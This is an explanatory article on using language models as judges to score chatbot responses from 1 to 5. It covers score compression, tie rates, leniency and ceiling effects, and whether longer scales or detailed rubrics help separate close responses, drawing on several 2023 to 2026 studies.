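# Scoring chatbot responses from 1 to 5 with a judge model: what the scores can and cannot distinguish when two responses are close

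## How a judge model scores a response from 1 to 5

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that evaluates another model's response. It substitutes for human grading, which is slow and expensive, and for answer keys, which most open-ended questions lack. The judge takes in the question, the response and a rubric (the written criteria for grading) and outputs a grade, often a whole number from 1 to 5.

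A judge model can score responses directly or compare them head to head. In direct scoring, also called pointwise or absolute scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it a score. In a head-to-head judgement, also called pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Direct scoring takes fewer judgements when there are many responses. Ten responses to one prompt need ten scores, but comparing every pair takes forty-five head-to-head judgements. A direct score is also meant to stand on its own. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark mathematical solutions, accordingly links direct scoring with rubric-based grading and feedback to students, and head-to-head judgement with collecting preferences. It is much less clear what a score can show when two responses are almost equally good.

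### Origins

The practice took shape in 2023. That March, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate news summaries and dialogue replies by filling in a form, one quality at a time, such as the coherence of a summary on a scale from 1 to 5. The model first turned the criteria into a list of evaluation steps, which was then added to the grading prompt. One digit usually dominated the raw scores, such as 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, and the models gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. As a result, many texts of different quality received the same score. To address this, *G-EVAL* weighted each possible score by its probability.

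*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, June 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 both to compare two responses head-to-head and to score individual responses from 1 to 10, and found that it agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. They warned that direct scoring may miss subtle differences between two particular responses, and that its scores are likely to change more than head-to-head results when the judge model changes.

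Both projects used general-purpose models as judges, whereas Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained a dedicated judge from an open 13-billion-parameter model. Their training data held 1,000 custom rubrics, each describing every score from 1 to 5, and 100,000 responses that GPT-4 had written to match a given score, 20,000 for each. On 45 test items, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship; GPT-4 reached 0.882. Each item had its own rubric, so the figure does not measure how well the judge separates two answers to the same question. To choose between two responses that the judge scored equally, Kim and colleagues let its scores vary randomly between runs and repeated the scoring until one response scored higher.

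### The prompt, the rubric and an example

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, and that two models answer.

Response A: "They keep for up to a week in the fridge, in the shell or peeled, if you refrigerate them within two hours of cooking. Any that sat at room temperature for longer should be thrown out."

Response B: "Up to a week, in the shell or peeled."

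Responses A and B are both correct, but B leaves out one useful caveat, so most people would probably call A slightly better. The single criterion in a short rubric might be whether a response is correct and gives the user what they need to act on it.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong, or does not address the question |
| 2 | Partly right, with an error that would mislead the user |
| 3 | Correct on the main point, but lacks something the user needs |
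| 4 | Correct and usable, with a small gap or some unclear wording |
| 5 | Correct, complete and clear |

A grader who considers the two-hour rule part of a complete answer would give A a 5 and B a 4. Another grader, who takes the question literally, could give both a 5. The rubric's wording supports either reading, and could even support a 3 for B if the rule counts as something the user needs.

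To get a score, a program pastes the question, one response and the rubric into a fixed template and sends the result to the judge. The template of Kim and colleagues contains, in order, a task description, the user's instruction, the response, a reference answer that would deserve a 5, the criterion and the five level descriptions. Other templates include much less. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) told their judges to consider helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity, labelled the five levels "very poor", "poor", "acceptable", "good" and "excellent", and asked for the number alone. Some rubrics describe only part of the scale. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of how to combine several judges' ratings, uses a rubric for grading research papers from 1 to 10 that describes scores such as 1, 3 and 5 and lets the judge use 2, 4, 7 and 9 for cases in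 between.

For the eggs, the program sends two separate prompts that differ only in the response. The prompt for B doesn't include A's caveat, so the omission can lower B's score only if the judge applies the two-hour rule from its training. A reference answer that mentioned the rule would help. In a head-to-head judgement, the prompt includes both responses, so it contains the caveat even without a reference answer.

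Many templates also ask the judge to explain its score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, distinguish between judges that write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so an explanation can influence the score only if the judge writes it first.

### From probabilities to a printed score

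Language models write in tokens, which are short units of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At every position the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Where the score belongs, most of the probability should fall on the digits 1 to 5. Write q(s) for the total probability of the tokens that express score s (the digit 4 may exist as one token with a space before it and another without). The probability of score s, given that the judge prints a valid score at all, is then

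p(s) = q(s) / (q(1) + q(2) + q(3) + q(4) + q(5)).

These five values are the judge's score distribution for that response. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same method for a judge that answers yes or no, and distinguishes the probability from the word the judge prints.

Suppose the judge's distribution for response A puts 0.05 on a score of 3, 0.55 on 4 and 0.40 on 5. To print a single score, a program can always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A then gets a 4, and the printed score doesn't show that a 5 had a probability of 0.40. The program can instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so that in 100 runs A gets a 4 about 55 times, a 5 about 40 times and a 3 about 5 times. The temperature setting controls which method is used. At 0 the program takes the most likely token, at 1 it draws from the model's own probabilities, and values in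 between favour the more likely tokens more strongly than those probabilities do.

Published studies use different temperatures, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. Gondara and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout. Kim and colleagues used a temperature of 1 because their judges wrote poorer feedback at 0. Liu and colleagues set GPT-3.5 to 0 but drew 20 scores per text from GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so they estimated them by counting how often each score appeared. Random sampling has a wider effect when the judge writes a justification before the score, because two runs may produce different justifications, and each leads to its own score distribution.

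The judge returns text, and software has to find the score in it, so the judge is usually told to use a set format. Zheng and colleagues asked for a short explanation followed by the rating in double square brackets, so that a simple search could find it. Judges do not always follow the format. Kim and colleagues found that an untrained Llama 2 model often wrote phrases like "Score: 4 out of 5" instead of the required ending. They added rules to catch such variants, but their program still could not read some outputs. Newer judges rarely cause this problem when the answer is short. In tests by Gondara and colleagues, software could read at least 99.8% of the verdicts from every judge in every format.

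Researchers also differ in how they handle a judge's failure to return a usable rating. *VoirDire* reads the rating from the field requested in the prompt and discards any output whose rating is missing, unreadable or off the scale. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, forces the judge to fill in a fixed data structure and retries a call up to three times. Discarding is harmless when failures are rare and random, but if a judge tends to break the format on a certain kind of response, such as very long ones, the remaining scores no longer represent the whole set.

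### What kind of number a score is

The five scores form an ordinal scale, so a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not represent the same improvement as the step from 4 to 5. In the egg rubric, a response moves from 3 to 4 by adding something the user needs, but it may move from 4 to 5 just by tidying up a sentence, even though each step adds one point.

Arithmetic on scores can mislead because the scale gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Suppose one model earns a 3 and a 5 on two questions and another earns two 4s, so both average 4. If the five levels are really worth 0, 20, 40, 80 and 90 points to users, the first model averages 65 and the second 80. If the levels are worth 0, 10, 20, 30 and 90 points, the first model averages 55 and the second 30. Both sets of values keep the order from 1 to 5, but the second model is better under the first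 set and worse under the other, and there is no way to tell from the scores which set is right.

Some researchers rely only on the order of the scores. *RECITE* (2026), a project on revising the entry criteria of clinical trials, labels its judge's 0-to-4 score ordinal and reports the share of outputs that score 3 or higher, which does not depend on the distances between levels. Averages remain common, and they are a reasonable shortcut as long as the conclusion does not depend on the steps being equal. Gondara and colleagues similarly warn that their own calculation, which codes five head-to-head verdicts as numbers from −2 to +2, assumes equal steps and can mislead near the ends of the scale.

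### What people use the scores for

Developers put judge scores to three main uses, and these differ in how much they suffer when a judge cannot tell close responses apart.

Comparing whole models requires the least precision from each score. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues averaged each model's scores over 160 turns, which gave GPT-4 8.99 out of 10 and GPT-3.5 7.94. Small differences can add up over many prompts, so no single question has to separate the two models. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, accepts that measures computed over a whole dataset can be adequate for this purpose. But if two models are close and the judge gives both a 4 on almost every prompt, there are few differences to add up.

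Best-of-n selection is more demanding. A system generates n responses to one prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Only the order within that prompt matters, so a judge's ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones doesn't help. In Landesberg's example, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the system must choose at random, and the expected quality is about 0.74. Nearly all of that loss comes from missing the 0.90 response; confusing the other three with one another would lower the quality by at most 0.02. The loss from tied scores therefore depends on how much the tied responses differ in quality. Gondara and colleagues studied a similar use, in which the judge picks the best response to each prompt to train another model.

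The scores can also act as rewards in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a simple baseline in which a judge rates each response from 1 to 10 and the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, becomes the reward. With a 1-to-5 scale, the same rescaling leaves only five possible rewards, 0.25 apart. Zhang and colleagues trained models with GRPO, a method that samples a group of responses to the same prompt (eight in their experiments) and reinforces those with higher rewards than the rest of the group. Their judges graded each response criterion by criterion, and the program combined the verdicts into one reward. When all eight rewards are equal, the prompt contributes nothing to the training. Partial ties also harm training. In their example, six responses get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs tie. The model can still learn to avoid the two weak responses, but it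 gets no information about which of the other six is best. If A and B were among those six, training would reinforce the answer without the two-hour rule as strongly as the answer with it.

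## Score compression and ties

Scores are compressed when they span less of the scale than the differences in quality warrant. To show compression, a study needs another measure of quality, such as human scores or known errors in the responses, because a long run of 4s could mean that the responses are all good.

### Leniency, ceilings and central tendency

Three patterns can bunch scores together. A lenient judge scores every response too high, and a severe judge scores every response too low. A judge with a ceiling gives good and excellent responses the same top score. A judge with central tendency avoids extreme scores, so it scores the worst responses too high and the best too low. The table gives a simple version of each pattern.

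| Score the response deserves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency of one point | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Central tendency | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Leniency does not change the outcome of most comparisons. If two responses deserve a 2 and a 3 but get a 3 and a 4, the better one still scores higher. Leniency causes ties at the top of the scale, where responses that deserve a 4 and a 5 both get a 5. Central tendency, where the judge avoids extreme scores, can cause ties at both ends of the scale.

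Suppose egg answer A, which includes the two-hour rule, deserves a 5, and egg answer B, which omits it, deserves a 4. The lenient judge and the judge with a ceiling give both answers a 5, and the judge with central tendency gives both a 4. Subtracting a point from every score would correct the lenient judge's average, but A and B would still be tied.

Central tendency can also be gradual. Let q be the quality of a response on the 1-to-5 scale, with fractions allowed, and suppose that the judge rounds

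3 + b(q − 3)

to the nearest whole number, where b is a slope between 0 and 1. Two responses whose quality differs by d are only b × d apart before rounding. If they are equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounding boundaries, they get different scores with a probability of about b × d, as long as that product is below 1. Responses half a point apart get different scores 50% of the time when b is 1, but only 20% of the time when b is 0.4.

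### Tie rate and effective levels

The tie rate is the share of response pairs that receive the same score. If a judge gives score s to a share f(s) of all responses, two responses drawn at random both get s with probability f(s)². The tie rate is the sum of these squares, and the number of effective levels is one divided by that sum. A judge that used all five scores equally often would tie 5 × 0.2² = 20% of random pairs and have five effective levels.

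Now suppose that a judge uses the scores 1 to 5 for 2, 5, 13, 55 and 25% of responses. The tie rate is

0.02² + 0.05² + 0.13² + 0.55² + 0.25² = 0.385,

so two random responses tie 38% of the time and the scale has about 2.6 effective levels. Nearly four-fifths of those ties are between two 4s.

Effective levels measure how widely a judge spreads its scores, not whether the scores are right. A judge that chose scores uniformly at random would have five effective levels, but its scores would carry no information about quality. A figure for the whole dataset can also hide ties between responses to the same prompt. If a judge gave every answer to an easy question a 5 and every answer to a hard one a 3, with equal numbers of each, the scale would have two effective levels and random pairs would tie half the time, but two answers to the same question would always tie. For best-of-n selection and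 training rewards, the relevant measure is the tie rate within each prompt.

Gondara and colleagues found that the measure they call "equally used levels" depended on the scoring format and hardly at all on which of their three judges gave the scores. When the judges could answer only yes or no, two or more responses tied for the top score in 77 to 78% of prompts. However, a comparison of more judges found large differences between judges using the same scale.

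### An audit of twelve judges

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a training dataset that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one for each prompt. The preferences come from GPT-4. Twelve open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, three of them trained specifically for judging, each scored the responses one at a time, without a reference answer, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The researchers drew ten scores per response at a temperature of 0.7.

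The rubric covered seven qualities at once, including helpfulness, truthfulness and safety. On the shorter scale, only a flawless response earned a 5. A response earned a 4 if it was helpful and mostly truthful but might "lack depth, completeness, or precision", which describes many competent answers.

On the 1-to-10 scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, one of the specialised judges, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Most scores lay between 7 and 9. The high averages could mean that the judges were lenient or that many of the rejected responses were good. The small gap between preferred and rejected responses is better evidence of compression, though nobody knows how large the gap should have been.

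Girrbach and colleagues measured run-to-run agreement by finding the most common of the ten scores for each response and counting how many of the ten matched it. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, had 70 to 80% agreement. Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2, a later version of the judge that Kim and colleagues trained, had only 40 to 50%.

A one-point difference between two responses can be due to chance. Suppose a judge gives a response a 4 in 75% of runs and a 5 in the other 25%. Two runs on that response agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so a second response with the same score distribution would get a different score 37.5% of the time, and either could score higher. If a less consistent judge gave both responses a 3 in 35% of runs, a 4 in 45% and a 5 in 20%, their scores would differ 63.5% of the time. Greedy decoding would make the scores repeatable, but both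 responses would get a 4 from either judge.

**Strict and lenient agreement.** Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge gave the preferred response the higher score. Lenient agreement also counts ties as correct. The difference between them is the tie rate, and whatever lenient agreement leaves out is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the rejected response higher. The judge's accuracy on the pairs it separated is therefore

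strict / (strict + 100 − lenient).

For Llama 70B on the 1-to-5 scale, strict agreement was 50.1% and lenient agreement was 92.6%. The model gave both responses the same score in about 42% of pairs and reversed the order in 7.4%. Of the pairs it scored differently, it ranked about 87% (50.1 / 57.5) correctly. The tie rates and accuracies in the table follow from the agreement figures in the same way, and all values are percentages.

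| Judge | Strict / lenient, 1–5 | Tied | Right when not tied | Strict / lenient, 1–10 | Tied | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1 / 92.6 | 42.5 | 87 | 61.2 / 88.3 | 27.1 | 84 |
| Selene 70B | 50.0 / 93.8 | 43.8 | 89 | 56.4 / 90.4 | 34.0 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7 / 87.5 | 51.8 | 74 | 38.9 / 83.1 | 44.2 | 70 |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.8 / 91.3 | 51.5 | 82 | 44.6 / 88.2 | 43.6 | 79 |
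| Qwen3 32B | 37.1 / 88.5 | 51.4 | 76 | 49.8 / 77.7 | 27.9 | 69 |
| ExaOne 3.5 32B | 29.1 / 86.2 | 57.1 | 68 | 32.9 / 80.6 | 47.7 | 63 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9 / 85.9 | 69.0 | 55 | 34.3 / 68.1 | 33.8 | 52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.9 / 88.0 | 47.1 | 77 | 49.9 / 80.8 | 30.9 | 72 |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4 / 91.6 | 62.2 | 78 | 42.7 / 82.4 | 39.7 | 71 |
| Selene 8B | 23.3 / 82.2 | 58.9 | 57 | 30.2 / 75.2 | 45.0 | 55 |
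| Llama 3 8B | 32.5 / 75.3 | 42.8 | 57 | 42.6 / 65.5 | 22.9 | 55 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 20.6 / 80.9 | 60.3 | 52 | 34.6 / 65.3 | 30.7 | 50 |

A judge's tie rate is a poor guide to its accuracy. On the 1-to-5 scale, the two Llama judges gave equal scores to almost the same share of pairs, but the larger one was right on 87% of the remaining pairs and the smaller one on 57%, not far above chance. InternLM 20B tied 69% of pairs and was right on about 55% of the rest.

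When a judge ties two responses, it may have a preference that it could have expressed on a finer scale, or it may have no reliable preference. Comparing its results on five-level and ten-level scales gives a rough idea of which is more likely. With ten levels, Llama 70B's ties fell by 15.4 percentage points. Its correct choices rose by 11.1 points and its reversals by 4.3, so on balance about 72% of the newly separated pairs were ordered correctly. InternLM's ties fell by 35.2 points, but its correct choices rose by 17.4 points and its reversals by 17.8, about what random guessing would produce. These are net changes, since a judge may also have tied or reversed some pairs that it had ordered correctly on the five-level scale.

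On the ten-level scale, the average tie rate across the twelve judges fell from 53% to 36%, and every judge became less accurate on the pairs it scored differently. This drop in accuracy would be expected if the additional pairs separated by the longer scale were mostly harder ones. If ties were broken at random, Llama 70B would choose the preferred response in 71% of pairs on the shorter scale and 75% on the longer one, while InternLM would choose it in 51% on both.

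The comparison between scales is flawed because the 1-to-10 prompt in the paper's appendix describes ten levels but tells the judge to write "an integer between 1 and 5". The many averages above 7 show that judges often followed the ten descriptions, but the contradiction may have affected some scores. The reference labels are GPT-4's preferences, so some of the apparent errors may be GPT-4's own. Every pair has a preferred response, so the audit cannot show when a tie was the right answer.

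The judges are small by 2026 standards, but a stronger model can give tied scores just as often. Landesberg had GPT-5 score responses separately and found ties in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, even though the scale ran from 0 to 100.

### Evidence from clocks, proofs and essays

Other fields, which have better measures of quality than GPT-4's preferences, provide evidence for each of the patterns. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested for central tendency with the clock-drawing test, in which a patient draws a clock face and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). They gave four models the rubric and 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

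Some compression towards the middle is unavoidable, because an error on a drawing that deserves a 0 or a 5 can only go in that direction. The researchers compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on human scores. They found that 34.0% of GPT-5's scores erred towards the middle, against 25.6% of the trained model's. GPT-5's average score also rose a little less steeply with the human score, but the slopes differed by only 0.049.

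GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one, but to 26 of those that deserved a 4. These numbers fit the explanation that GPT-5 could not tell the two groups apart at least as well as they fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that it can recognise a 5 but gives it too rarely. At the other end of the scale, GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two that deserved a 1, so it could tell those groups apart but applied too strict a standard for a 0. In this study, then, a tie at 4 seems to hide little usable information about which drawing is better, while a tie at 1 seems to hide quite a lot.

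The result applies only partly to chatbot responses. The drawings were spread evenly over the six scores, but most chatbot responses are at least passable, so a reluctance to give the lowest score would matter less. A habit of giving a 4 to responses that deserve a 5 would matter a great deal.

The clearest case of a ceiling is in mathematics. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, collected nine model-written solutions to each of a set of research-level problems, four correct and five wrong, and had judges score them from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges' scores clustered near 10, especially the larger model's, even though more than half of the solutions were wrong. Two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores for the same solutions over much of the scale.

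Despite the ceiling, the Qwen judges' scores partly separated better solutions from worse ones. Son and colleagues averaged 64 scores per solution and measured how often a correct solution scored above a wrong one, counting a tie as half. The larger Qwen judge reached 69.5%, about the same as the two GPT-OSS judges at 69.0% and 71.4%. An average of 64 whole numbers can take many more values than a single score, so it can separate two solutions that would usually both get a 10. Similarly, two judges can order chatbot responses about equally well and still produce very different numbers of ties. The accuracy figures carry over less well to chatbot responses, because a correct proof and a wrong one differ more sharply than two acceptable answers.

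Essay scoring gives a rough estimate of the slope b. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared judges' scores on 258 essays by learners of English with the average score from two human raters, on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. They tested three language models and, with two forms of question, Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. For each point that the human score rose, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points.

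Disagreement between human raters also lowers this figure, so a value below 1 does not prove compression. One rater's scores rose by 0.50 for each point of the other's. If the raters' errors are independent, a judge with no compression would therefore reach about 0.67 against the average of the two. Dividing the judges' figures by 0.67 gives a b of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. By the rounding rule above, two essays half a point apart would then get different scores about a fifth to a third of the time.

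The essay judges scored more harshly than the human raters. Of the human ratings, 36.3% were 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% in any of the five sets of judge scores. In one of Jev's two forms, adding one point to every score raised exact matches with the human score from 13.4% to 50.4%, but tied pairs stayed tied.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such findings. Twelve judges scored Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Regression to the mean can make compression look more severe than it is. The essays with the highest human scores include some that a rater overrated, and any fair second opinion will tend to score those lower. The reverse happens with the essays that have the lowest human scores.

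To remove the effect, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays with two human raters each, grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. All 11 judges in this test still showed compression on two sets. The compression disappeared on the third set and reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives, where the judges spread their scores more widely than the human rater did. Compression therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, and evidence from essays cannot establish how much to expect in scores for chatbot responses.

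Rao and Callison-Burch included a small set of chatbot responses with human scores, from a dataset called HelpSteer2. The three language models scored these responses 0.26 to 0.48 points below the human raters on average, so language models do not always score chatbot responses leniently. For complexity, the human raters gave 10 of the 90 responses a 4, but none of the 450 scores from the three language models and the two forms of Jev was a 4 or a 5. Complexity is not the same as quality, so this is only indirect evidence about overall scores.

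### Possible causes

Researchers have suggested several causes of compression, which experiments have only partly separated. The coarse scale has the most direct support, since all twelve judges in the audit produced fewer ties when the scale had ten levels. Girrbach and colleagues also attribute compression to the scale's fixed ends, and propose computing scores from the judge's probabilities or internal activity, so that they can take any value in between.

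Girrbach and colleagues suggest that a judge without a reference answer scores generously because most responses look strong in isolation. Their audit did not include a reference answer, so it did not test this. Landesberg came closer to testing it. When GPT-5 was given both responses and could answer A, B or tie, it almost always chose A or B, although separate scores had tied nearly 60% of the same pairs. But the prompts also differed in whether they asked for a choice or a number, and Landesberg attributes much of the difference in results to the coarse scores.

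Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the 1-to-5 score and added a reference answer worth a 5. On two sets of chatbot responses, this changed 35 to 49% of the scores from five judges. GPT-4o's changed scores moved by an average of 1.2 points on one set and 1.6 on the other. Comparison with a reference answer therefore strongly affects individual scores, but these figures count changes in both directions, so they do not establish that it spreads the scores out or breaks ties.

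The lack of a second response to compare against also cannot fully explain score compression. In the mathematics study, the Qwen and GPT-OSS judges scored the same solutions one at a time with the same prompt, but only the Qwen scores clustered at the top of the scale.

Human raters often avoid extreme scores, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to do the same when developers train them on human preferences. None of these studies tested that idea by comparing a model before and after such training. The difference between the Qwen and GPT-OSS judges is consistent with it, but those models differ in many other ways. Training a model specifically to judge does not always reduce ties. In the audit, Selene 70B tied about as many pairs as Llama 70B, and the smaller Selene and Prometheus-v2 tied more pairs than Llama 8B.

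Zhang and colleagues also tested whether medical language makes a model cautious. They removed the clinical terms from the prompt and presented the task as a check of image quality. GPT-5 then gave a score of 5 to only 5% of the drawings that deserved it, down from 22%, so the medical wording had apparently helped.

**Vague level descriptions.** The essay rubric's levels for grammar differ mainly in words such as "many", "some" and "minimal", while its levels for cohesion name things a reader can look for, such as transitional words. The judges matched the human score on 36 to 45% of essays for cohesion, close to the human raters' 45%, but on only 0.4 to 19% for grammar, where the raters reached 50%.

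This is weaker evidence against vague wording than it looks, because the slope, averaged over the five sets of judge scores, was 0.34 for both traits. The judges were far more severe on grammar, which accounts for much of their lower accuracy there. Concrete descriptions may thus correct the general level of the scores without spreading them out. The two traits may also differ for reasons unrelated to the wording, since Rao and Callison-Burch did not test rewritten descriptions. Perplexity's Decider, another classifier, read the same descriptions and in one form matched the human scores 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched each other, so the wording alone does not force a judge to score too low.

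Adding scored examples to the prompt is another way to make the levels concrete. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 30 example clocks, five for each score. GPT-5 then gave a 5 to 52% of the clocks that deserved one, up from 22%, but it gave a 0 to only 41% of the clocks that deserved one, up from 35%. The equivalent for a chatbot judge would be sample responses at each level of the rubric, which none of these studies tried.

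## Longer scales and more detailed rubrics

If a judge gives two slightly different responses the same score, the obvious remedies are a longer scale or a more detailed rubric. A longer scale helps only if the judge's assessments of the two responses already differ, but by too little to show on the short scale. A more detailed rubric can also help when the judge would otherwise not account for the difference, as long as the rubric covers it.

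### What a scale from 0 to 100 adds

Gondara and colleagues changed only the scoring format and kept the responses, the judges and most of the prompt fixed. They used 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of several models' answers to each prompt. Three judges (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.5 9B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B) judged every response in five formats. In three formats, the judge saw one response and answered with accept or reject, a score from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. In the fourth, it compared each response with a fixed, fairly good response to the same prompt, and in the fifth, it compared every response with every other in a small tournament.

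The table gives the range across the three judges. The last column shows how often the judge's top choice matched GPT-4's; a random choice would match 35.7% of the time.

| Format | Random pairs tied | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48.1–50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48.3–58.2% |
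| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 53.7–61.6% |
| Comparison with a fixed response | 26–37% | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 39.6–52.6% |
| Tournament | 4–7% | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 37.8–54.4% |

The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many levels as the 1–5 scale, but only two to three times as many effective levels (one divided by the tie rate). An entropy-based measure gives slightly higher counts, up to 4.4 for the short scale and 12.4 for the long one, and leads to the same conclusion.

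Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the long scale's 101 possible scores. Multiples of five made up 75% of Nemotron's scores, 96% of Qwen's and nearly all of DeepSeek's. Four values (45, 65, 75 and 85) accounted for 70% of DeepSeek's scores.

Under the rounding rule given earlier, how often a judge separates close responses depends more on the size of the steps it uses than on the scale stated in the prompt. On the 1-to-5 scale, a judge with a slope of 0.4 separated responses half a point apart only 20% of the time. On the 0-to-100 scale, the same compressed difference is 5 points. A judge scoring in steps of ten, roughly as DeepSeek did in the upper part of the scale, would separate the two responses 50% of the time. A judge that actually scored in steps of one point would always separate them.

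The tie rates of 10 to 14% make the long scale look better at separating close responses than it is, because they come from random pairs, most of which answer different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the top score was still tied 40 to 47% of the time.

The longer scale also reduced ties more than it improved choices. When DeepSeek moved from the short scale to the long one, the share of prompts with a tied top score fell from 60% to 45%, but its top choice matched GPT-4's only 2.5 percentage points more often. Qwen gained 4.4 points and Nemotron 5.4. Part of the reason is that breaking a two-way tie at random already picks the better response half the time, so removing 15 such ties in 100 prompts could add at most seven or eight correct choices, and DeepSeek gained about a third of that. The extra levels added some information, but many of the new distinctions either did not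 change the outcome or favored the worse response.

These figures hold only for greedy decoding. Averaging repeated scores, or weighting each score by its probability, would remove many of the ties even on the short scale. The reference labels are GPT-4's scores, so a judge that tends to score as GPT-4 does would seem more accurate than it is. All the responses also come from one dataset.

### Whether the format matters for training

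Gondara and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect a model trained on the selected responses. Using only DeepSeek's scores, they kept the top response to each prompt, took the best 10, 25 or 50% of those, and fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a small language model, on them. As controls, they selected responses at random or by length, or trained on the whole pool. They ran each condition three times, producing 66 models. Four other judges then compared each model's answers to 300 new prompts with the answers that GPT-4 had rated highest.

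When the researchers kept 50% of the top responses, selecting them by a judge's scores from 1 to 5 raised the win rate by 5 to 11 percentage points over random selection, depending on the evaluating judge. Scores from 0 to 100 raised it by 4 to 9 points. No format beat another under more than one of the four evaluating judges.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points between formats, and its confidence intervals include differences of 6 points or more. The accept-or-reject format did worse than the 1-to-5 scale in all twelve combinations of evaluating judge and selection rate, which suggests that it may be slightly worse in general. The results show no similar sign that the 0-to-100 scale is better than the 1-to-5 scale.

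The formats led to similar models even though they selected different data. At the 10% rate, the sets chosen by two formats shared on average only 2% of their combined examples. Many different selections may therefore have been good enough for this purpose, in which case a tie between two good responses matters little here, though it would still matter to a user who has to choose between two particular answers.

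### Why some studies favour short scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had twelve graduate students and six language models score each of 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They then compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group scores consistently higher than the other. The intraclass correlation was 0.853 for the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 for 0 to 10 and 0.840 for 0 to 100.

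Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so even the short scale was not coarse. A rater could give a 4.3 out of 5, and the averages of six or twelve scores could take still more values. Their comparison therefore tests the effect of the numbers at the ends of the scale and provides no evidence about ties between whole-number scores. The best scale varied with the task. On MT-Bench, the only one of the six benchmarks made of open-ended chatbot questions, the 0-to-10 scale did best, with 0.570 against 0.517 for 0 to 5 and 0.470 for 0 to 100. Only 25 items came from each benchmark, so that order could easily change in a larger sample.

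Even if the 0-to-5 scale matches human scores most closely, it might not be the best scale for separating close responses. Suppose people give egg answer A an average of 4.6 and egg answer B an average of 4.2. A judge that gives both answers 4.4 is within 0.2 of the human scores, but it ties them. A judge that gives them 3.6 and 3.2 is one point too low on both, but it puts them in the right order. The second judge is better for choosing between the answers, although the first is better for reporting how good a chatbot is on an absolute scale.

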